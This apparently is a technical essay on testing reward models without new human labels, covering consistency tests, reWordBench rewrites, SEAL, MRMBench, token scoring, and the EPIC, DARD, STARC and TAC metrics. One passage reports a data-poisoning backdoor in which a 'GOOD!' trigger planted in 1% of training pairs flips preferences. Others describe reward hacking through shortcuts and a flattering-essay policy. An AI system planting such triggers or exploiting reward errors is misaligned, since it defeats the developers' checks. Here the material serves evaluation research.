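Chen and colleagues also say that their reward model surpasses all open-source ones, but their main comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2. If Wizwand's scores are right, a version of that model is more than ten points ahead of theirs on both tests.

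## Can a reward model be tested for consistency and robustness without new human labels?

Measuring ranking accuracy requires labelled pairs, and collecting new ones is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get more out of existing labels. They can change a prompt or an answer in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict, then check whether the reward model's scores match the expected result. They can also study what the reward model has learned by examining its scores or internal activity, and neither approach involves training a policy.

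### Contrast Instructions

In 2023, Shen and colleagues proposed a test called Contrast Instructions, which uses pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. They built it from four existing datasets, which cover StackExchange questions, translations, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They used SimCSE to convert each prompt into a vector, then kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. (Identical prompts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones usually score much lower.) The upper limit is meant to exclude prompts that mean the same thing. The datasets already contained an answer that people preferred for each prompt, so the test needed no new labels.

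One of their examples is a pair of questions about RAM and ROM, two kinds of computer memory. Suppose prompt A asks what RAM does and prompt B asks what ROM does. Answer a correctly describes RAM, and answer b correctly describes ROM. A reward model can score all four combinations. These scores are invented:

| | Answer a (describes RAM) | Answer b (describes ROM) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A (RAM) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
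| Prompt B (ROM) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Response consistency compares two answers to one prompt, and instruction consistency compares one answer under two prompts:

response consistency = share of items with r(A, a) > r(A, b)

instruction consistency = share of items with r(A, a) > r(B, a)

This reward model passes the response check because, for the RAM question, it scores the description of RAM at 1.2 and the description of ROM at 0.9. It fails the instruction check because it scores the description of RAM at 1.2 for the RAM question but at 1.6 for the ROM question.

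Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model on each dataset. Its average response consistency was 53.6% and its average instruction consistency was 49.4%. Guessing would score 50%. Three of them also took the test on 100 randomly chosen items, and their majority verdict scored 82.8% and 81.7%, respectively. They knew how the test worked, and one person would probably do slightly worse than the majority, but these advantages can't account for a gap of about 30 points.

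Some items have no clear answer even for people. For example, the two tweets in one pair both say that EJ Manuel was the first quarterback picked in the NFL draft, and each tweet's paraphrase would nearly fit the other.

Shen and colleagues then tried to raise consistency without showing the reward model any examples in the test's format. One method, ConvexDA, changes the training data. A program makes five versions of each answer by swapping in synonyms, places them on a two-dimensional map, and replaces the original with a version from the map's outer edge, so the training set stays the same size. The other method, RewardFusion, changes the scoring. It finds training examples almost identical to the new prompt and answer (a similarity above 0.95) and averages their rewards with the new answer's reward, giving closer matches more weight.

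| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on examples in the test's format | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed in either case. Shen and colleagues call the gains in the last row unfair because that reward model had been trained on the same kind of question.

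### Is a chance-level score harmless?

Instruction consistency compares rewards for different prompts. The standard training loss does not determine the offset between prompts, so a low consistency score may be harmless.

Suppose that 1 point of every score in the ROM row is an arbitrary offset. Subtracting it would leave scores of 0.6 and 1.0. The description of RAM would then score higher under the RAM question (1.2) than under the ROM question (0.6), and the reward model would pass. Its ranking of the answers to each question would not change, so best-of-N would pick the same answer. An instruction consistency of 49.4% could therefore come from offsets between prompts rather than an inability to tell RAM from ROM.

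We can remove the offsets by adding up the scores of the two correct combinations and subtracting those of the two incorrect ones:

(1.2 + 2.0) − (0.9 + 1.6) = 0.7

With the ROM row at 0.6 and 1.0, the result is still 0.7. It also equals (1.2 − 0.9) + (2.0 − 1.6), the sum of the two gaps that response consistency already checks, so instruction consistency adds nothing new once the offsets are gone. Shen and colleagues expected instruction consistency to be the lower of the two scores, because training teaches a reward model to rank answers and not prompts, but they still treat the low score as a defect.

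The objection doesn't apply to response consistency, where both answers belong to the same prompt. A score of 53.6% there means the reward model ranks the wrong answer higher almost half the time. Whether this harms a policy depends on how often the policy would write such an answer.

### Did the more consistent reward model help?

Shen and colleagues compared two policies on StackExchange, where the standard reward model's response consistency was 50.1%. Human raters scored the answers of the policy trained with this model 92.4% for relevance, compared with 92.2% for the policy trained with the more consistent reward model. This suggests that the standard reward model's failure did not lead its policy to answer the wrong question often. Both policies started from a model that had already learned to answer StackExchange questions, so they probably seldom wrote the kind of mismatched answer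 that the test uses.

Only usefulness clearly improved, by about 7 points (p < 0.01). GPT-4 also graded the same policy higher, at 3.89 instead of 3.44 out of 10 for single questions and 3.18 instead of 2.39 for conversations with a follow-up.

The more consistent reward model did seem to help, but it's hard to say why. Relevance, the quality closest to what Contrast Instructions measures, didn't change. According to the main text, the more consistent model had trained on examples in the test's format, and those examples may have taught it something else useful. But its ordinary accuracy on StackExchange was nearly the same, at 67.9% compared with 67.3% for the other model. Contrast Instructions can reduce the need for human ratings like these only if the result holds for other reward models.

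### Rewriting the test without changing the right answer

A reward model should notice when a small edit changes what a prompt means and ignore edits that don't matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests the second property by rewriting RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, so the old labels still apply.

| Type of rewrite | Examples |
|---|---|
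| Fixed templates | Ten quotation marks on each side of the text; spaces around punctuation; a meaningless phrase at the end |
| Realistic noise | A paraphrase by Llama 3 70B; five rounds of translation into Spanish and back; typing errors; a missing word |
| Changes for one subject | Shorter variable names in code; a different layout for the result of a math problem; a "jailbreak" prompt, which tries to talk a model out of its safety rules |

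The test compared rankings rather than raw scores. Putting an answer in ten quotation marks makes it uglier, so a reward model might reasonably score it lower. But if both answers are changed in the same way, their order shouldn't change. Comparing rankings also avoids the problem with offsets, because both answers belong to the same prompt.

All ten reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the RewardBench pairs were rewritten, and some rewrites pushed accuracy well below 50%. Among the seven models that output a score (the other three were generative), the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate on 18 of the 28 rewrites. A developer who chooses a reward model by its RewardBench score might therefore pick one that does worse than another on slightly different text.

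The math pairs in RewardBench show how this can happen. Every correct solution puts its result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could get these pairs right by looking for the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. It was evidently doing some of the math, because a model that relied only on the box would have scored close to zero. But its original score made it look much better at math than it was.

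Some of the rewrites are less realistic. One adds the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program and "# good" after each line of the worse one, which might also make a programmer hesitate. The drops on paraphrases and typing errors are more relevant, since a policy will phrase the same point in many ways and users make typing mistakes.

Shen and colleagues also tested for tampering. They altered 1% of a reward model's training pairs by putting "GOOD!" in front of an answer and marking that answer as preferred. The resulting 7-billion-parameter reward model favoured an answer that people had rejected 85.5% of the time when "GOOD!" was added to it. Its accuracy on normal pairs was 74.6%, compared with 75.3% without the tampering, so developers could hardly detect the problem from ordinary accuracy. An attacker would need access to the training data, which Shen and colleagues consider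 unlikely.

### Training for robustness

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each answer y in the HelpSteer2 data, with a human rating s, Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase y′. The loss for one answer was:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first part pulls the reward towards the human rating. The second, with α = 10, penalizes any gap between the reward model's scores for the answer and its paraphrase. If the human rating is 3 and the model scores the answer 3.0 and the paraphrase 2.5, the first part is zero and the second is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The paraphrase needs no new human rating because its score only has to match the original's.

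| RewardBench category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, rewritten pairs | Regularized, original pairs | Regularized, rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The reward model with the penalty ("regularized") was less accurate than the standard one on the original pairs and more accurate on the rewritten ones, except in Safety, where it was less accurate on both. Its Safety accuracy fell by only 5.8 points after rewriting, compared with 9.2 for the standard one, so choosing by the size of the drop alone would have favored the less accurate reward model. Random scoring would also do well on that measure, because rewriting the pairs would not be expected to lower its accuracy.

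The penalty targets only paraphrases, but it didn't always help with them. The drop on paraphrases fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points in Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 in Safety, but hardly changed in Chat Hard (6.6 to 6.4) and rose in Reasoning (4.9 to 5.5). Most of the improvement came on other kinds of rewrite. Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that the training generalizes well. They may be right, but it also means that nobody knows exactly what the reward model learned from the penalty.

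To test the effect in practice, they used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and also trained policies on the picked answers. Outputs obtained with the regularized reward model won up to 59% of comparisons, as judged by Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases. This link between the judge and the reward model's training is weaker than in the experiments on preference leakage, because the paraphrases taught the reward model to score two wordings equally rather than to prefer Llama's. Still, a judge from another model family would have been better.

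Other researchers now use the benchmark to compare training methods. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses it to compare its method, Crome, with a standard reward model and an earlier robust one, across several base models.

### SEAL: which features earn a higher reward?

A reward model may favour the right answer because it is harmless, or because it is cheerful and well written. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects. They studied two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, one before and one after training on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every answer for 19 features. The developers wanted the reward model to learn two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper calls the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, "spoiler"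 features.

They then fitted a regression:

reward = prompt effect + β₁ × (harmless) + β₂ × (eloquent) + ...

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Its coefficient β, the feature imprint, is how much the feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same. The prompt effect is a separate constant for each prompt, so it absorbs any offset in reward between prompts.

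Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, so the reward model went from scoring harmless answers slightly lower to scoring them much higher. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 gives the harmless answer an 89% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 0.81 gives the eloquent one a 69% chance. Eloquence still has a large effect on the score, but this may not be a flaw, since people may reasonably prefer well-written answers.

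Imprints depend on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward would double the imprints. The comparison here is fair because the two reward models' scores cover similar ranges, from −6.9 to 7.1 before training and from −8.5 to 6.2 after. Comparing unrelated reward models would require putting their scores on a common scale.

The second measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the answer that people rejected gets the higher reward. It was 26% after training. This is simply 100% minus ranking accuracy, measured on data that the reward model had trained on. What Revel and colleagues add is a comparison with the earlier reward model and with GPT-4's labels:

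| Before training on the dataset | After | Share of pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

GPT-4 also usually disagreed with the human label on the pairs where the reward model stayed wrong. Revel and colleagues suggest that noisy labels are partly responsible. This is plausible because if 16% of the labels are wrong, as 73% agreement between raters would imply, even a perfect reward model would show 16% resistance. But GPT-4 and the reward model may also be making the same mistake. GPT-4's labels are a limited check because they favored neither answer in 73% of pairs.

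For the third measure, alignment robustness, another language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%, a slightly smaller drop than the 5 to 12 points that Wu and colleagues' standard reward model lost on paraphrases. Revel and colleagues looked for features that explained the new errors and found a statistically significant effect only for sentiment. The odds of an error rose by a factor of 1.13 when the preferred answer became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 would raise a 10% chance of error to about 11%.

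### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and only the last layer reduces this to a single reward. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, skip that last layer. Their benchmark, MRMBench, works in four steps:

1. Freeze the reward model, so that its weights can't change.
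2. Run it on 10,000 to 15,000 labelled answers and collect the representations.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the representation.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 other answers.

They repeat this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from two existing datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness and HelpSteer for the rest. In the easy version of the benchmark, each classifier chooses between two labels, such as harmful and harmless. The hard version adds a third, such as slightly harmful.

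If the classifier does well, the representation contains information about that quality, but the reward may not depend on it. A reward model could represent verbosity accurately and ignore it in the final score, which might be what the developers want. Much of the information was also there before reward training. On the easy version, the best of the 8-billion-parameter reward models that Huo and colleagues highlight averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the chat model it started from.

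Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, which looks suspicious. The most likely explanation is that about 91% of the test answers have the same label and the classifiers chose it nearly every time. If so, the complexity task reveals almost nothing about those reward models, although it counts for a sixth of their average.

Huo and colleagues checked their benchmark against trained policies. They trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and then used each one to train the same starting policy with PPO. For every quality, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the hard version and its policy's win rate was above 0.8.

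This is better evidence than a single pair of policies, but ten reward models is a small sample. A measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.95. The ten models also differ mainly in size and amount of training data. Increasing either tends to improve everything at once, so almost any sensible test, probably including ordinary accuracy, would correlate with the results. A harder test would use reward models with the same size and amount of data but different kinds of preference data.

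Huo and colleagues also used the representations to filter answers during PPO. They calculated typical representations for each quality, such as harmful and harmless, and ignored any answer whose representation was far from all of them, on the theory that its reward was less trustworthy. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random. The win rates come from one random seed, so the 5-point gain over ordinary PPO needs to be replicated.

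### Scoring every one-word answer

All the tests so far use collected answers, so they can miss strange behaviour on other answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided relying on collected answers by having each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and these vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

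The ten reward models were all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, but they ranked the tokens very differently. Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" first, and the one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly fragments of computer code.

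Both models also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people. Of the Llama model's roughly 128,000 tokens, only one scored lower than "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mainly in rejected answers in the training data, so the reward model learned to treat the words themselves as harmful. A test set of ordinary answers could easily miss this.

Raw scores can't be compared between these reward models. One model's scores for the tokens averaged −30.4, and another's averaged 16.6. Christian and colleagues therefore compared how the models ranked the tokens. Reward models with similar positions on RewardBench tended to rank tokens alike, and sharing a base model also made rankings more similar, though by less. This suggests that a reward model keeps some tendencies of the language model it was trained from.

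Christian and colleagues next looked for patterns using word lists that rate how positive or negative a word is. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed on average, though in only five of the ten models. Common words also tended to get higher scores, partly because positive words are more common in English. For a prompt about the "best" thing, the effect of word frequency was significant in all ten models, but in only two after the researchers adjusted for sentiment. For the "worst" thing, it was significant in eight even after this adjustment.

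It is unclear how much this matters for RLHF. A policy that starts from a decent chatbot won't answer the question with a fragment of code, so the order of the code fragments at the bottom of the ranking is irrelevant. The low scores for groups of people are more worrying, because a policy does write about people, and penalizing a word for a group could make the policy mention that group less. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer answers, but they created those answers by searching for extreme scores, which also produces text that no policy would write.

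### Which labels do these tests still need?

| Test | Labels it reuses | Labels from a language model | Do offsets between prompts affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | The answer people preferred for each prompt | None | No |
| Instruction consistency | The answer people preferred for each prompt | None | Yes |
| reWordBench | RewardBench's preference labels | None, but a model writes some of the rewrites | No |
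| SEAL | Human preference pairs | 19 features per answer | No, the regression removes them |
| MRMBench | Ratings of six qualities | None | No, it doesn't use the rewards |
| Scoring every token | None for the ranking; word lists and public votes for interpreting it | None | No |

None of the tests requires new human labels, but all except the last depend on existing ones, so any errors in those labels carry over. If the wrong answer in a RewardBench pair is labeled as better, every rewritten version of that pair will be mislabeled too. Automatic rewriting can add further errors, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand. Revel and colleagues found that some of GPT-4's feature labels changed when they used a different model.

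A developer can test a reward model's stability without preference labels by counting how often a harmless rewrite reverses its ranking of two answers. Suppose a rewrite turns 20% of the rankings from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by only 12 points, but 28% of the rankings have changed. The developer could count these reversals on any prompts, including ones from the policy they are about to train. However, the count doesn't measure quality, since a reward model that always scored the longer answer higher would show no reversals under many of the rewrites.

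Developers can test a reward model without human labels by damaging a good answer and checking that the model scores the original higher. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, made such pairs from image captions, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one. A program produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. They used the pairs to train reward models, but similar pairs could serve as a test. The choice of edits matters a great deal. Two of their reward models, trained on different subsets of the edits, got similar scores on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting made-up details in captions. Another learned to tell a correct caption from the caption of a different image with 99% accuracy, but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model.

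## Can reward functions be compared mathematically, without training a policy?

The tests so far check whether a reward model ranks particular answers correctly or consistently. Reinforcement learning researchers have also tried a more general approach, calculating the distance between two reward functions. If one of them is the ground-truth reward, researchers can use the distance to measure how good the other is without training a policy on it.

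The first metric for comparing reward functions without training a policy dates from 2020, three years before Shen and co-authors wrote that the field had no proper intrinsic metric. They could hardly have used it on StackExchange answers, though, because it needs a reference reward, and those answers have none. Its inventors tested it on mazes and simulated robots, where researchers write the ground-truth reward themselves.

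### Why do raw differences mislead?

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the average gap between two reward functions' scores can be large when the functions rank policies the same way, and small when they rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates an enormous gap but doesn't change which policies are better. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs creates only a tiny gap but reverses every preference.

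Another harmless difference is potential shaping. Suppose a programmer gives a maze robot a bonus for moving towards the exit and takes the bonus back if the robot retreats. The robot may learn faster, but the best route stays the same. In general, the programmer can give every state s a number Φ(s) and add this to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. When a reward model scores a single answer, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and no state follows. So potential shaping subtracts Φ(prompt) from every reward for that prompt, which is the same prompt-dependent shift as before.

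### How EPIC works

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a metric that ignores these harmless differences, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two steps.

The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with a corrected one:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

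S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers all the rewards for leaving state s by some amount, it lowers the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. For single answers, the formula amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward.

The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of corrected rewards and turns it into the Pearson distance:

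distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 between functions that differ only by shaping and scale, and 1 between exact opposites. The table compares several invented reward functions with a reference function that assigns rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to three answers to the same prompt.

| Rewards for the three answers | After subtracting the average | Correlation with the reference | Distance |
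|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | −10, 0, 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 30 | −10, −9, 19 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0, −1 | −1 | 1 |

The second row has a ranking accuracy of 100% but a distance of 0.24, because EPIC takes the size of the gaps into account.

The first step matters only when there is more than one prompt, since correlation already ignores a constant added to every reward. Suppose there are two prompts, and the reference gives rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the answers to each. Another function gives the same rewards but adds 5 to all those for the second prompt. The distance between the two functions is 0 with the first step, but would be 0.59 without it.

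### What does a small EPIC distance guarantee?

Gleave and colleagues proved an upper bound on policy regret, the true reward lost by using the policy that is best for the learned function instead of the one that is best for the ground truth:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the ground-truth rewards. K depends on the coverage distribution, the collection of situations on which researchers compare the two functions. If one of the two best policies does something 50 times as often as it appears in that collection, K must be at least 50. If either policy does something that never appears there, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply.

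The bound is very loose. In the example with rewards 1, 3 and 2, the best policy for the learned function picks the second answer, which loses 1 point of true reward. Weighting the three answers equally gives K = 3. With γ = 0 and ‖R‖ as the root mean square of the rewards (2.16), the bound is 16 × 3 × 2.16 × 0.5, or about 52, but no choice could lose more than 2 points. The bound is more useful as a proof that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero than as an estimate of its size.

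Gleave and colleagues also trained policies to test whether the distance predicts policy quality. In their main experiment, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They calculated the distances in one maze, then trained policies in that maze and in another with the wall moved. The returns below are ground-truth rewards, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, same maze | Return, changed maze |
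|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, version 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, version 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

When the coverage distribution includes both random and expert moves, the distance separates the two good learned functions from the three bad ones. It doesn't rank the functions well within each group, which is what a developer choosing between two similar reward models needs. For example, the function learned from preferences is further from the ground truth than the one learned from labels, but the policy trained on it did better in the changed maze.

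Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward function to have a misleadingly low EPIC distance from the ground truth. It matches the ground truth everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random moves seldom reach that spot, so the distance is only 0.02, but a trained policy goes straight there. The flattering essay in the earlier invented example illustrates the same problem. EPIC detects the error only if the researchers happen to include that spot in the comparison.

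The distance can also reveal problems that training a policy would hide. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained with it chooses A and looks perfect. If A becomes unavailable, the policy chooses C, the worst option. The two functions learned from demonstrations had a related problem. The policies trained alongside them scored about −5, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished functions scored −27 and −31.

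### DARD and the teleporting robot

EPIC's first step pairs states with next states at random, so it needs rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. This is fine for a hand-written reward function, but a learned one wasn't trained on such transitions and could assign them any reward.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) therefore draw the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. Their metric, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), still removes potential shaping and then computes the Pearson distance, but it mostly evaluates rewards on transitions close to ones that could really occur.

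One test compared DARD with EPIC on a simulated robot arm. The policy trained on a reward function learned from labels had an average return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for the policy trained on one learned from preferences. With random actions as the coverage distribution, EPIC put the worse reward function slightly closer to the ground truth (a distance of 0.165, compared with 0.182 for the better one). DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse one and 0.050 for the better one. But if neighbouring events all have nearly the same reward, subtracting their average, as DARD does, leaves little except noise.

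Language models have a version of the teleporting problem. EPIC draws its actions from the same distribution in every state, so the average for "Why is the sky blue?" would include the reward for answering with a cover letter. Reward models may be unreliable on such answers, since the standard one in the study by Shen and co-authors performed close to chance at distinguishing matching answers from mismatched ones. Anyone adapting EPIC to chatbots would do better to average over plausible answers to each prompt, following the same idea as DARD.

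### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues found a deeper problem with EPIC, which concerns rewards that depend on luck. Suppose an agent presses a green or a red button, and then a fair coin lands heads or tails. These are two invented reward functions:

| | Green, heads | Green, tails | Red, heads | Red, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 11 | −9 | 9 | −11 |
| Second function | 9 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

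Under the first function, green earns 1 point on average and red loses 1. The second function reverses these values, so the two rank the colors in opposite order. But both also add 10 points for heads and subtract 10 for tails, and the agent can't influence the coin. This shared coin reward dominates the correlation, so the correlation is 0.98 and the EPIC distance is only 0.10. Making the coin reward larger can bring the distance as close to zero as we like.

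A metric is sound if a small distance always means low regret. More exactly, there must be a constant U that works for every pair of reward functions. If the second function rates policy 2 at least as highly as policy 1, then switching from policy 1 to policy 2 may lose at most this much reward under the first function:

U × (reward of the best policy − reward of the worst policy) × distance

In the coin example, switching from green to red loses 2 points, which is the full range between the best and worst policies. No fixed U can allow that loss as the distance goes to zero, so EPIC isn't sound. Skalse and colleagues use the same kind of construction to prove that no "EPIC-like" metric is sound, meaning any metric that removes potential shaping and scale but not differences due to luck. This doesn't contradict EPIC's bound, which depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range between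 policies. Raising the stakes on the coin increases that size without giving the agent more to gain.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of metrics that fix this problem in three steps:

1. Remove potential shaping and average each reward over the possible next states. In the example, this leaves 1 and −1 for the first function, and −1 and 1 for the second.
2. Divide by the size of the result, so that scale doesn't matter.
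3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions, which is now as large as it can be.

All STARC metrics are sound. They are also complete, meaning that a large distance always reflects a real risk, because some switch between policies that is acceptable under the second function loses at least a fixed constant times the range times the distance. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. EPIC isn't complete, because it can give a positive distance between two such functions. Skalse and colleagues show that any two sound and complete metrics agree up to constant factors, so they don't expect substantial improvements on STARC.

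The experimental evidence is more modest. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. In a test with the robot arm, distances had to be estimated from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two functions that differ only by potential shaping, where the correct distance is 0, and 1.71 for a function and its exact opposite. The five reward functions still came out in the expected order, but the regret guarantee applies to the true distance, not to a noisy estimate. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions.

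Most of the difference between EPIC and STARC disappears for a reward model that scores single answers, because nothing random happens between the answer and its score. The difference would matter again for a long conversation, where the user's next message is partly random.

### Can a reward model with a tiny error still produce a terrible policy?

Yes, and the reason has nothing to do with the choice of metric. In 2024, Fluri and co-authors proved that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low regret. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

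| Answer to the sky question | Share of the training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| The sea | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering essay | 0.1% | 0 | 3 |

The learned reward is wrong only about the essay, so its average error on the training data is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003. Its ranking accuracy on pairs from the same data, excluding pairs with equal true rewards, would be about 99.8%. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward always writes the essay and gets no true reward, which is the highest regret possible here. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. With β = 0.2, the ideal policy still writes the essay 98% of the time.

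We can work out when a low error would be enough. The policy chooses the essay over the scattering answer because the learned reward overrates the essay, underrates the scattering answer, or both. The regret therefore can't exceed the sum of those two errors. If every answer makes up at least a share p of the training data, the sum can't exceed the average error divided by p:

regret ≤ average error / p

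In the example, this gives 0.003 / 0.001 = 3, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible regret is 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0001. A low enough average error therefore guarantees low regret in principle, but how low it must be depends on how rare the rarest answer is.

This condition can't realistically be met for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token answers, so p is practically zero.

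The coverage distribution also strongly affects the metrics in this example. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.09 if we weight the three answers by their share of the training data, and 0.77 if we weight them equally. The larger distance is a useful warning, but we get it only because we already knew to include the essay. Weighting all possible 50-token answers equally would mean comparing reward models almost entirely on gibberish.

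### Where would a reference for language models come from?

Apart from the choice of answers, the main obstacle is finding a reference reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues write that a reward function can rarely be compared with a ground-truth reward outside benchmarks. A human preference shows only which of two answers someone likes better, not by how much.

In principle, researchers could recover the gaps from many votes on the same pair, because under the Bradley-Terry model the gap equals the log-odds of the vote. With 100 voters per pair, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.2 for an evenly matched pair. But 1,000 pairs would take 100,000 votes and cost $130,000 to $155,000 at the labor prices quoted earlier. The result would also be meaningless if the voters wanted different things.

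Gleave and colleagues suggest training a stand-in for the ground-truth reward on a large set of human data, and a gold reward model could serve as one. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.2 of the ground truth, a reward model 0.15 from the stand-in is at most 0.35 from the ground truth. A second reward model 0.25 from the stand-in is at most 0.45 from the ground truth, but it could still be closer than the first, since its distance could be as low as 0.05. For human preferences, nobody can measure how far the stand-in is from the ground truth.

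Their other suggestion is to calculate the distances between many reward models and look for clusters. They reason that the reward models in a larger cluster are more likely to be right because several methods arrived at the same result. I doubt this would work well for language. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model rank words more similarly, so a large cluster may only reflect a popular base model.

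### Using human preferences as the reference

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, avoid the need for a reference reward. Their trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) compares a reward function's ranking of trajectories with a person's ranking. (A trajectory is everything an agent does in one attempt at a task.) It is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings:

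TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the person ties. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. Rescaling the rewards or adding potential shaping doesn't change it, as long as the trajectories start in the same way.

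This looks like the missing metric for chatbots, but for ordinary preference pairs it adds very little. Without ties, X and Y are zero and the formula becomes:

TAC = (P − Q) / (P + Q) = 2 × accuracy − 1

The 75.6% accuracy of Shen and co-authors' standard reward model would be a TAC of 0.51.

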